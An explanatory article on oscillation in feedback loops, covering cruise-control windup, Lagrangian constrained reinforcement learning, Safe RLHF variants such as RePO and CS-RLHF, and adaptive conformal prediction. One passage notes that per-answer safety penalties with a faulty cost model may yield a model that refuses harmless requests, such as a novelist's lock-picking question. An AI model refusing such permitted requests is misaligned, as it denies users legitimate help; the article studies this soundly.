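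Engineers call this build-up *integral windup*. Åström and Murray simulate it in a car with cruise control on a hill so steep that even full throttle can't hold the set speed at first. The stored error keeps growing until the car is back at that speed, about 20 seconds after it reached the hill. By then the total is so large that the throttle stays fully open, and the car goes well over the set speed before it settles some 15 seconds later. Feeding the difference between the requested and the actual throttle back into the stored total keeps the total near the limit. This removes the overshoot, which clearly matters more for a car than keeping the exact average. The average is no longer exact because time above the set speed no longer offsets the time below it.

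Tu and Giesecke let misses keep pushing the stored level down even after the range is as wide as it can get. They can therefore guarantee that the long-run miss rate won't be far below its target, but to rule out a rate far above it, they have to assume that even the widest range misses rarely enough.

### Swings that the loop sustains

In the two simple loops, swings stay the same size only if the gain is exactly 2, or exactly 1 with the delay. A real system is unlikely to hit either value by accident, so lasting swings usually need something else to keep them from growing or dying out.

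Limits on how far the count can move can turn a runaway loop into a regular swing around its target. At a gain of 2.2 without delay, the deviations run 10, −12, 14.4 and would keep growing. If the count can't move more than 15 reports from the target in either direction, the deviations then alternate between −15 and 15, with a mean of zero. If the count can rise 15 above the target but fall only 5 below it, they alternate between −5 and 6, with a mean of 0.5. With limits on both sides, the mean can therefore end up above or below the target.

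On-off correction swings for a simpler reason, which is that its corrections are never small enough to let the loop settle. Suppose the tool has only two thresholds, a low one that produces 60 reports a week and a high one that produces 40. If the company switches to the high threshold after every week above 50 and to the low one after every week below 50, the counts run 60, 40, 60, 40, like those of system C. Åström and Murray explain that on-off control overreacts because a tiny change in the deviation moves the correction across its full range. They add that the result is often acceptable if the swings are small, as with a household thermostat.

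Hägglund compares on-off control to driving a car with only two pedal positions, no gas and full gas. Constant switching keeps the average speed where the driver wants it, but "the control action is poor". On-off control can also miss the target on average. If the two thresholds produced 70 and 40 reports, the loop would still alternate every week and the mean would be 55.

On-off swings are regular enough that engineers produce them deliberately to tune controllers. Many commercial controllers have a button that temporarily replaces the normal correction with an on-off one. Åström and Murray describe how the process soon settles into a swing with a constant period, and the controller uses the swing's size and period to set its own gains. An older method raises the gain until the loop begins to oscillate and then sets it at about half that value, but loops tuned by this older method tolerate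 changes in the process poorly.

### Swings from outside and from noise

A measured swing can have a cause outside any feedback loop. Reports might rise every weekend because people post more, whatever the threshold. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that busy servers cause GPT-4o's daily rhythm. That would also be an outside cause, since nothing in their experiment adjusted the model in response to its grades.

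Feedback can reduce or enlarge a swing with outside causes, depending on how fast the swing is. Suppose outside causes alone would make the count alternate between 10 above and 10 below the target. In the loop without delay, the correction for a high week arrives in a low week and makes it lower. The count settles into alternating between 20/(2 − k) above and below the target, where k is the gain. This deviation is 13.3 at a gain of 0.5 and 20 at a gain of 1. A gain of 1 deals best with a lasting shift like system D's, bringing the count back to target after one week, but it doubles the fastest swings.

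No feedback loop can correct a sudden change before measuring it. In the servers that Wang and colleagues studied, a program might claim a large block of memory without warning, and exceeding the memory limit crashes the system. Moving towards the limit very slowly didn't prevent crashes in their experiments. They set a goal below the limit, with a larger margin where test runs had shown more variation, and used the strongest correction whenever memory use passed that goal. In one case the limit was 495 megabytes and the goal was 445. Their method met the required limits in all six test cases. Assuming the variation follows a bell curve, they calculated that the margin alone gives an 84% probability of staying on the safe side of the limit.

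The third source of swings is chance. Suppose the true level of reports is constant and the weekly counts scatter around it with variance V. A company that corrects at a gain of 1 treats each week's random deviation as a real change. Each count then contains this week's deviation minus last week's, which doubles the variance to 2V. At a gain of 0.2, the variance is only about 1.1V. A loop that adjusts an AI system after a few runs can have the same problem, because much of what it measures may be run-to-run variation.

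Noise can also produce something that looks like a cycle. In the delayed loop with a gain of 0.8, a single disturbance sets off swings with a period of between six and seven weeks, which shrink by about 11% a week and would soon disappear. If a fresh random disturbance arrives every week, the swings continue as irregular waves of roughly the same length, which engineers call *filtered noise*. The standard deviation of the count is then twice that of the disturbances.

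The company could separate some of these causes by leaving the threshold alone for a few months. A swing imposed from outside would continue, one sustained by the loop would stop, and filtered noise would turn into ordinary scatter. The last two are harder to tell apart while the loop is running, although a sustained swing keeps its size and timing, whereas waves of filtered noise vary in height and their timing gradually drifts. The drawback of the test is that nothing corrects a lasting shift in the number of reports while the threshold is fixed.

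## Can safety training meet its limit on average while breaking it repeatedly?

Some methods for training AI systems to be safe contain a feedback loop much like the moderation company's, except that a computer makes the adjustment thousands of times. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and changes itself to earn more reward. A delivery robot, for example, might earn a point for each parcel it delivers. *Constrained reinforcement learning* adds a cost, such as the number of times the robot bumps into something, and a limit on that cost. The system should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost, the average over many attempts, within the limit.

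The usual approach turns the limit into a penalty. Training maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

where λ (lambda) is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the price in reward of one extra unit of cost. If λ is too low, the robot ignores the limit, and if it is too high, the robot hardly dares to move. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so training learns it, by raising λ after violations and lowering it when there is room to spare:

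new λ = λ + η × (cost − limit), or zero if that would be negative

λ is updated by the same rule the company used to adjust its threshold, so it is an integral correction. The average cost can therefore stay above the limit only if λ keeps growing.

### Why the cost and its penalty chase each other

Constrained training can swing without the delay or high gain that the moderation loop needed, because λ and the robot's behaviour both change cumulatively. A new threshold changed the number of reports directly, whereas a new λ only changes the direction in which the robot's behaviour moves from then on. λ rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, even after the cost starts to fall, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The cost then keeps falling far below the limit until λ has come down again.

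The smallest problem that behaves this way is to choose x to minimise, and λ to maximise, the product λx. Here x plays the part of the cost's deviation from its limit, and λ may be negative to keep the arithmetic simple. The solution is x = 0 and λ = 0, where neither side gains by moving alone. If each side always moves in the direction that helps it most, then

rate of change of x = −λ
rate of change of λ = x

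The squared distance from the solution is x² + λ², and it changes at the rate 2x(−λ) + 2λx, which is zero. The path is therefore a circle around the solution and never gets closer to it.

A computer has to update x and λ in discrete steps, and the swings grow if it updates both simultaneously. With a step size of η, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², or by 1.01 when η is 0.1. At that step size, starting from x = 1 and λ = 0, one turn takes about 63 steps and leaves the pair 37% further out than it began. Over that turn x averages about −0.001, although it falls to −1.17 and climbs back to 1.37. Smaller steps reduce the growth but don't make the swings shrink. If the computer updates λ using the new x instead of the old one, the path follows a closed loop instead of spiralling outwards.

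Training has *average convergence* if the average of all the versions produced so far approaches the solution, and *last-iterate convergence* if the newest version does. The circular path converges only on average. This matters because a developer normally releases one version. A developer who instead kept every version and picked one at random for each task would meet the limit in expectation, but some of those versions would break it.

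### Adding friction

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained these swings in the language of control theory. They start from an equation that Platt and Barr derived in 1988:

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x) ∇g = 0

In this equation, x stands for all the system's adjustable parameters, ẋ for their speed and ẍ for their acceleration. g(x) is the violation, ∇g is the direction in which it grows fastest, and α is the multiplier's learning rate. A weight bouncing on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term acts like the spring, pulling the system back towards the limit, and Aẋ acts like friction.

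The friction comes from the curvature A = ∇²f + λ∇²g, where f is the quantity that training minimises (here, the reward with its sign reversed). The product λx has no curvature, so A is zero and the weight oscillates forever. Platt and Barr proved that if the friction acts in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, though it may swing on the way. The curvature of a large neural network is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

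Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with the ordinary method and plotted its cost and λ over time. The two curves rose and fell 90 degrees apart, which is a quarter of a cycle. They call this lag characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller. Their remedy gives λ three parts:

λ = K_P × (current deviation) + K_I × (accumulated deviation) + K_D × (recent rise in cost), or zero if that is negative

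This method is called PID after its proportional, integral and derivative parts. The ordinary method has only the integral part. The proportional part starts to lower λ as soon as the cost begins to fall, which damps the swings. In the λx problem with steps of 0.1, a proportional weight of 1 shrinks them by about 5% a step. The derivative part raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit and does nothing when the cost falls.

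The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. In most of the environments, the ordinary method made the cost swing, or overshoot the limit and settle slowly. Stooke and colleagues then compared settings on four tasks, with cost limits of 25, 50, 50 and 200 per episode (one attempt of up to 1,000 steps). They measured safety by adding up only the excess over the limit during training, so periods below the limit did not offset periods above it.

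Proportional weights of 0.25 and 1 improved this total on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. On the most closely examined task, most of the swings shrank to the level of background noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and the robot still earned relatively high rewards when K_I was below 0.1, which left a thousandfold range of usable values. On the task with a limit of 200, the derivative part also removed the initial overshoot.

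Raising K_I alone also removed the swings in cost, but with K_I at 0.1 and no proportional part, λ swung from one extreme to the other and the robot earned less reward. The effect of the controller settings also depends on the scale of the reward. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by ten, the loop behaved as if they had divided every controller setting by ten, so the designer doesn't fully control the effective gain. They largely removed this problem by rescaling the cost's influence on training to match the reward's.

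Each point in these comparisons is the average of four simulated runs, and the theory covers an idealised version of training. The results therefore support the diagnosis well, but they don't guarantee anything about another system.

A learned penalty can also wind up, like the cruise control on its hill. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) consider a system that must stay safe with 99.9% probability. An untrained system falls far short, so λ climbs fast, but even a perfectly safe one beats the requirement by only 0.001, so λ then falls by just 0.001 a step. If the system were safe half the time for its first 100 steps, λ would rise by 49.9 and then take 49,900 steps of perfect safety to return, during which the system would be far too cautious. Their fix pauses or slows the accumulation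 while the shortfall is large. They report that the full method reduced both swings and excess caution in a car-following simulation.

### Two ways to add up violations

Theorists judge a learning method by its *regret*, the total amount by which it falls short over all its episodes. For a safety limit, *weak regret* adds up the signed violations, so a cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one, while *strong regret* adds up only the positive violations. If the violation alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 for 1,000 episodes, the weak regret is 0 and the strong regret is 500 × 0.2 = 100.

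A method passes the usual test if its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the average violation per episode then approaches zero. The alternating system passes on weak regret but fails on strong regret because it broke the limit in every second episode.

In 2020, Efroni and colleagues asked whether any method that learns a multiplier could keep strong regret low. They had proved that methods based on linear programming, which solve for the best safe behaviour directly, could do so. They could prove only a weak regret guarantee for multiplier methods, which need less computation and suit large systems better. They attributed the weaker result to the swings in behaviour.

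*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a first answer. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task made up of successive choices. The paper's method keeps strong regret to roughly the square root of the number of episodes, but it has to start from behaviour known to be safe by a known margin, and it solves a harder optimisation problem in every episode.

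Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found a cheaper method that doesn't need a safe starting point. It adds *regularisation*, a mild pull on both sides of the loop. One pull favours behaviour that keeps some randomness in its choice of actions. The other makes the multiplier leak:

new λ = (1 − ητ) × λ + η × (cost − limit)

where τ (tau) sets the strength of the leak, and λ stays between zero and a fixed maximum. In the λx problem, a leak on both x and λ with η and τ both at 0.1 multiplies the squared distance by about 0.99 a step, so the path spirals inwards.

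The leak has a price. Once λ stops changing, the rule gives

cost − limit = τλ

so the loop comes to rest slightly above its limit. With τ at 0.02 and λ at 5, the excess would be 0.1. The identity for the mean deviation no longer forces the average to zero, because the multiplier has forgotten part of what it accumulated. Müller and colleagues deal with this by using a weaker leak for longer runs, and they point out that a designer can also set the limit a little stricter than necessary.

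Müller and colleagues prove that strong regret over K episodes grows no faster than K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The share of episodes with a violation above any chosen size therefore approaches zero. But the bound on the average violation shrinks very slowly, as K^(−1/14), so halving it takes 2^14, or 16,384, times as many episodes. With a square-root regret bound, four times as many would be enough. Their method did better in practice than the theory suggests, but only with settings chosen by experiment. The settings from the proof needed many episodes before they showed any benefit.

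Their small simulation had five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They generated the task at random but made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise the system can easily satisfy the limit and the swings don't appear. They ran each method five times at each of six settings, with 4,000 episodes per run, and reported results for the setting with the lowest strong regret. The ordinary method kept breaking the limit, while the regularised method's swings died down.

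By weak regret, however, the ordinary method did better, so a developer who compared the two methods on total signed violations would have picked the one that kept swinging. Müller and colleagues conclude that the ordinary method's strong regret will grow in proportion to the number of episodes. They infer this from swings that persisted to the end of the runs, since the plotted totals might still look as if they were levelling off.

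Müller and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate made the ordinary method swing faster without making the swings any smaller. This seems to contradict the Safety Gym results, where a faster multiplier made the swings both shorter and smaller. The λx problem suggests an explanation. Müller and colleagues used one learning rate for both the behaviour and the multiplier, and when both rates rise together, the system goes through the same cycle faster.

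Stooke and colleagues sped up only the multiplier. If λ moves α times as fast as before and x moves as before, the circle becomes an ellipse on which αx² + λ² stays constant. When the swing begins because λ is too low, as it was in both studies, the largest deviation in x and the length of the cycle are both proportional to 1/√α. A multiplier a hundred times faster would make the swings in cost a tenth as large and a tenth as long. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

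How much the swings matter depends on where the training takes place. When a robot learns among people, every violation happens in the real world, and Müller and colleagues remark that driving overly safely in the next episode doesn't make up for having crashed into a wall. For reward, they think it may be reasonable to let good episodes offset poor ones. A language model usually trains on stored prompts, and most of its answers during training reach nobody. Swings then matter mainly because the developer has to stop training somewhere in the cycle, though they can test several saved versions before choosing one.

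### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Language models have a second cancellation problem, which would remain even if λ settled perfectly. Developers commonly train them by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm. The reward model scores helpfulness, and the cost model gives each answer a score meant to be above zero if the answer is unsafe and at or below zero if it is safe. Training maximises the average reward and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost at or below zero.

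That average is taken over prompts. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts, where one answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". This trade is hard to defend because the person who receives the unsafe answer gains nothing from a very cautious answer to somebody else.

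Their method, RePO, takes the positive part of each answer's cost before averaging. In the example this gives (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the violation still counts in training. An answer that is already safe trains the model only to be more helpful, with no reward for extra caution. An unsafe answer trains it on a mixture of reward and cost, with more weight on cost as λ grows.

After each batch of answers, the penalty λ rises in proportion to the average of the positive parts. Since these are never negative, λ can't fall, so it can't cycle as an ordinary multiplier does. If the step size is constant, the total rise in λ divided by the step size equals the sum of the batches' average positive parts. Unlike the corresponding identity for the mean, this one involves no cancellation. It holds until λ reaches the ceiling that Peng and colleagues impose to keep the penalty manageable.

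One experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average made the model no safer, because it already met that limit. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

The main comparison used two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. It included Safe RLHF and SACPO. Like Safe RLHF, SACPO limits the average cost, but it learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cost model scored the answers to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 judged the answers to a largely different set.

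| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
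| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

A model can meet the cost limit on average and still give many unsafe answers. With Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was almost seven points better than the limit required, but the cost model scored 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe answers on both models, according to both judges. It also raised the helpfulness score slightly, by 1.01 and 0.16 points, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20.

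These results are weaker evidence against averaging than they look, because RePO also had the lowest average cost on both models. Some of its advantage may come from reducing cost more overall. RePO on Llama and Safe RLHF on Alpaca ended with nearly the same average cost (−12.43 and −12.50) and share of safe answers (91.5% and 90.6%). The match may be a coincidence, since the base models differ. A fair test would compare the two methods on one model at equal average cost.

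RePO doesn't make every answer safe either. Even the cost model that supplied the training signal rated 4% of Alpaca's test answers and 9% of Llama's as unsafe. GPT-4 rated 28% and 31% as unsafe. The two trained models, at three and seven billion parameters, are also very small by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to a leading commercial system.

### Should training enforce the limit on every answer?

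In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also reject the learned multiplier, because it guarantees safety only on average over training. But they keep the limit on the average cost across prompts. They argue that enforcing it on every sample would mean a worst-case constraint over all possible answers, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". Training would then keep focusing on whichever answer currently scored worst, and a single bad score could dominate it.

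They assert this in one sentence and don't report a test of it. The worry is reasonable for a strict limit on the worst answer, but RePO doesn't impose one in practice. It averages the positive parts, so each unsafe answer counts in proportion to how far it exceeds the limit, and a single outlier in a large batch has limited influence. RePO also caps λ, which turns the strict constraint in its theory into a strong penalty. The gains on Alpaca and Llama suggest that such a penalty can work without ruining helpfulness, at least on models of that size.

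The objection is stronger if the cost model makes mistakes. With a limit on the average, a safe answer that wrongly scores 3 can be offset by better scores on other answers. With a penalty on every answer, training discourages that safe answer, which may produce a model that refuses harmless requests.

Pandit and colleagues give reasons to expect such mistakes from Safe RLHF's cost model. It learns partly from comparisons, which must rank one answer as more harmful even when both are harmless. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the language model answers that you can't without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The cost model rated this harmless reply as unsafe, apparently because of its keywords.

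However, the two papers' results differ widely on how strict Safe RLHF's cost model is. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, it accepted 90.6% of the answers from Safe RLHF's own language model. In Pandit and colleagues' experiments, it accepted 94 out of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues' prompts came from a collection that includes attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, which might explain part of the gap. A gap this large could also mean that the papers used different versions of the cost model or interpreted its scores differently.

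The method of Pandit and colleagues, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ × positive part of (average cost − limit)

with a fixed λ. A fixed penalty can't accumulate, so it removes one of the two accumulators behind the cycle. It does switch on and off as the average crosses the limit, and the result may be the small, rapid swings of an on-off controller. In their theorem, the best solution exceeds the limit by no more than ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. For a largest reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be 100. In practice they use a moderate value that they choose by experiment, without working out the largest reward, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they actually trained.

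Because CS-RLHF takes the positive part after averaging, its penalty would be zero for Peng and colleagues' two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. But its new cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones much less. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, a perfectly safe answer is only 0.1 below the limit. It would take nine of these to offset one answer that scores 1, so at most a tenth of the answers could score 1. Much of the trouble in the RePO example comes from a scale with almost no bound on how safe an answer can be rated, and a developer can fix that without enforcing the limit on every prompt.

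The test results favour CS-RLHF over Safe RLHF. On 120 unfamiliar prompts designed to defeat safety training, the new cost model classified 106 of CS-RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Human judges saw a much smaller gap. On 1,172 prompts, they found CS-RLHF's answer less harmful 677 times, Safe RLHF's 455 times, and neither 40 times. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons can't separate their effects. The human judges also compared CS-RLHF with two versions of SACPO but not with RePO, so the disagreement over enforcing the limit on every answer remains untested.

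## Can a long-run guarantee hold while protection fails for long stretches?

A forecaster predicting next week's number of reports can give a range, such as 40 to 60, instead of a single figure. Such a range is a *prediction set*, a set of possible answers that should contain the true one. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. With a coverage target of 90%, the forecaster's range may miss the true number in one week out of ten.

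*Conformal prediction* sets the width of a forecast's range from past errors. Suppose the forecaster sorts the errors of 99 past forecasts from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 12 reports. The range for next week is then the new forecast plus or minus 12. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the range has a 90% chance of containing the answer, however poor the forecasts are. This argument requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that every ordering of the results is equally probable, and data that drift or oscillate don't meet that condition.

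### Sets that widen after a miss

For data that change over time, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a feedback loop called *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI). It replaces the fixed miss rate of 0.1 with a working rate a(t). A working rate of 0.05, for instance, means using the 95th of the 99 errors, which gives a wider range. After each case the rate changes:

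a(t+1) = a(t) + γ × (0.1 − m(t))

Here m(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a success, and γ (gamma) is the step size. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005. At that step size, a miss lowers the rate by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes undo one miss.

When the rate falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so the next case can't be a miss and the rate rises again. When it goes above 1, the set is empty, the next case must be a miss, and the rate falls. The rate therefore never strays more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1, and the identity for the mean deviation does the rest. Starting from a rate of 0.1, after T cases

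|share of misses − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses to make the method fail.

The bound takes a long time to become useful. With a step size γ of 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. For a daily forecast of share prices, that is about 70 years of trading. A step size ten times larger cuts this to 1,900 trading days, but Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps can make the method oscillate between small and large sets.

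### What the guarantee permits

Suppose the true answer falls inside ACI's range 1,800 days in a row. The working rate climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the range shrinks to almost nothing. If conditions then worsen, the method can miss 223 days in a row before its range includes every possible answer. It would then have missed on 11% of all 2,023 days, well within the bound, but someone who started relying on it on day 1,801 would have had no protection for most of a year.

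A method can also meet a 90% coverage target without learning anything. If it gives every possible answer on nine days out of every ten and no answers on the tenth, its coverage is exactly 90%, but none of its prediction sets is useful.

On real data, ACI did much better than its guarantee requires. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks and tracked its coverage over 500-day windows. On the four stocks they show in detail, coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. A method that kept its miss-rate setting fixed strayed far from 90% coverage, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these four stocks because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI performed well on all 12. But a 500-day window is too long to reveal short failures. If ACI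 missed every day for three weeks, the window's coverage would fall by less than three percentage points.

### What extra control terms changed

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, rebuilt this loop with three terms, much as Stooke and colleagues had done for the safety penalty:

- *Quantile tracking* adjusts the width of the range directly instead of adjusting a working miss rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it proportional control, although they show that it accumulates past misses, as an integral correction does.
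- *Error integration* adds a correction that stays mild while the running surplus of misses is small and becomes very strong when it is large.
- *Scorecasting* takes the place of the derivative term. A second model predicts how large the next error will be, so the range can widen before the misses begin.

The table shows three of their comparisons. Widths are comparable only within a test.

| Test and target | Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Median width |
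|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths in California, 80% | Official forecast | 82% | 6 | 512 |
| | All three terms | 86% | 2 | 688 |
| Electricity demand, 90% | ACI | 89.9% | 3 | 0.426 |
| | All three terms | 90.1% | 2 | 0.175 |
| Amazon share price, 90% | ACI with a cap on width | 89.0% | 21 | 61.7 |
| | Quantile tracking only | 88.7% | 9 | 44.3 |

The official COVID-19 forecast combined many models and predicted deaths four weeks ahead. Its average coverage was 82%, slightly closer to the 80% target than the 86% of the version with all three terms. But in the winter wave of 2020–21 the official ranges missed in eight weeks out of ten, because the forecast kept predicting too few deaths. The version with all three terms missed in three of those weeks, helped by a scorecaster that had learned from the same mistakes in other states. Its ranges were also 37% wider on average, which probably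 explains some of the improvement. The official forecast had no coverage guarantee, so its bad winter isn't evidence against ACI's theory, but it shows that a forecast can have average coverage close to its target and still miss in most weeks of a crisis.

The electricity test comes closer to the nine-and-one method. ACI's coverage was almost exactly on target, but more than a tenth of its ranges were infinite. When Angelopoulos and colleagues raised the step size on Amazon's share price to stop the coverage from oscillating, ACI again kept its coverage close to 90% by frequently giving infinite ranges.

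A practitioner might cap the width, which removes the infinite ranges but also the guarantee. With the cap and the larger step size, one version of the Amazon test had 21 misses in a row. Quantile tracking keeps its guarantee and had almost the same average coverage, but it missed nine days in a row. If misses were independent and occurred at about its average rate, the chance of a nine-day run anywhere in the test would be only a few in a million.

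The other two terms, error integration and scorecasting, have limits too. On Google's share price, error integration steadied a deliberately slow tracker for most of the series, but its coverage began to oscillate again towards the end. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to the integral's long memory. Once the running total covers several years, overall coverage can be close to 90% while recent coverage is far from it. They suggest adding up misses over a recent window only. Scorecasting helped where errors followed a pattern, such as the daily cycle in electricity demand. Where there was no pattern, it could add noise and make coverage less stable.

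### Scoring each day separately

Average coverage allows days of too much protection to offset days of too little. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) say this measures the "gap of average" when what matters is the "average of gaps". They prove that a method which gives only empty or all-inclusive sets can have perfect long-run coverage. They propose *training-conditional regret* instead. Each day's set has some chance of containing the answer, given all the past data, and the regret is the expected sum of the daily distances between that chance and 90%. These distances are never negative, so they can't cancel, just as violations can't in strong regret.

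The nine-and-one method's coverage is 0.1 above target on nine days and 0.9 below it on the tenth. The signed gaps add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 1.8 every ten days, an average of 0.18 a day for as long as the method runs. A variant could choose at random each morning, giving the empty set with probability 0.1. Before the choice, its coverage is 90% every day, so it would show no gap if measured then. Liang and colleagues therefore measure the chance of coverage after any such random choice, when this variant's coverage is either 0 or 1.

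However, nobody can observe the chance of coverage on a single day, only whether the set contained the answer. Using the observed result instead doesn't work, because even a perfect method would be 0.1 away from 90% on each success and 0.9 away on each miss, so it would also average 0.18 a day. The measure therefore suits proofs and simulations better than records of a system in use.

Liang and colleagues also give a method that keeps this regret low. It works in rounds, each three times as long as the last, and recalibrates the width after each round on that round's data. If it detects a change, it ends the round early and restarts with short ones, so that new data soon set the width. Their detector adds up signed coverage errors, and they point out that an oscillation can defeat a simple version of it. Suppose coverage is 95% for 50 days and 85% for the next 50. By day 100, a sum that starts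 on day 1 is back to zero, while one that starts on day 51 has reached −2.5. The detector therefore checks every starting day in the current round and uses the largest result, after adjusting for length.

If the data change abruptly N times in T days, the regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. The average daily distance from 90% therefore shrinks towards zero as long as changes are rare. No method of the same general type can achieve a better rate. These results describe growth over very long runs, and the constants are loose. At the theorem's alarm threshold, even several thousand misses in a row might not trigger the detector, so a practical version would need a lower threshold.

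The theory also assumes that each day's data are independent of every other day's, although their distribution may drift or jump. That assumption fails for share prices, epidemics and electricity demand, which all depend on the recent past, and for any system whose outputs influence its later inputs. Liang and colleagues get a guarantee about individual days, but they give up ACI's main attraction, which is that it assumes nothing about the data.

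### What it costs to enforce the average

A strict long-run guarantee can itself cause swings. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) ask how much accuracy a method must give up in calm conditions to guarantee its average in all conditions. In calm conditions, the best possible sets have exactly a 90% chance of coverage every day. Their misses still come at random, so the total number drifts away from 10% of days. After 10,000 days, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30 around the expected 1,000.

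Gui and colleagues require the surplus to stay within κ × T^(1−β) on every data sequence, where κ (kappa) is a constant and a larger β (beta) means a stricter limit. They measure the downside by *disagreement*, the number of days on which the answer falls inside the method's set or the ideal set but not both. The table shows the limit when κ is 0.5 and how fast disagreement grows in calm conditions.

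| β | Surplus allowed after 10,000 days | Disagreement, best possible method | Disagreement, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ±315 | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | ±50 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | ±8 | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

The limit of 315 is so far outside the usual range of chance that it almost never matters. The limit of 8 is well inside that range, so even a method given the ideal sets would repeatedly have to use worse ones to keep its total within the limit. The change, which Gui and colleagues call a *phase transition*, comes at β = 0.5, where the limit grows at the same rate as the random surplus. Up to that point, disagreement grows no faster with the guarantee than it would from learning the right width. Beyond it, the guarantee determines how fast disagreement grows. A coverage record that always stays much closer to 90% than chance would allow is therefore suspicious.

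A *truncated* method achieves the best rate. It uses ordinary conformal sets unless the next result could break the limit. If a miss would take the surplus too high, it gives every possible answer, and if a success would take it too low, it gives the empty set. ACI does worse because it moves its threshold after every observation, even when nothing has changed. In 500 simulations of 250,000 steps each, Gui and colleagues started ACI at the correct threshold, but it still built up disagreement faster than the truncated method at all three values of β. At β = 0.5, making a run 100 times longer multiplies the disagreement by 10 for the truncated method and by about 32 for ACI.

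This comparison covers only calm conditions, and the truncated method may perform much worse after a sudden change. Suppose it has run for 10,000 days at β = 0.5 and has no surplus, and every later error is larger than any before the change. The ordinary sets then miss for about 1,100 days, until the new errors make up a tenth of the record. The truncated method therefore misses 55 days in a row and reaches its limit. It then behaves like the nine-and-one method, giving every possible answer on roughly nine days out of ten and missing on the tenth. Gui and colleagues list how to keep sets informative under drift among their open questions.

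### The case for a long-run guarantee

Defenders of ACI can reply that no stronger guarantee is available without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that with arbitrary data, guaranteeing coverage at a given moment would require infinite ranges. An opponent who sees a finite range can always put the answer outside it. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, explicitly replace the probability that conformal prediction guarantees for each case when data are exchangeable with a guarantee about the average when the data may be anything.

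The same paper treats the width of the ranges as a separate goal, because ACI and its successors generally guarantee coverage but not short ranges. It cites Srinivas (2026) for a proof that no useful guarantee about width is possible against an unrestricted opponent. The paper's own method keeps the coverage guarantee on all data and gives shorter ranges when the data are more orderly.

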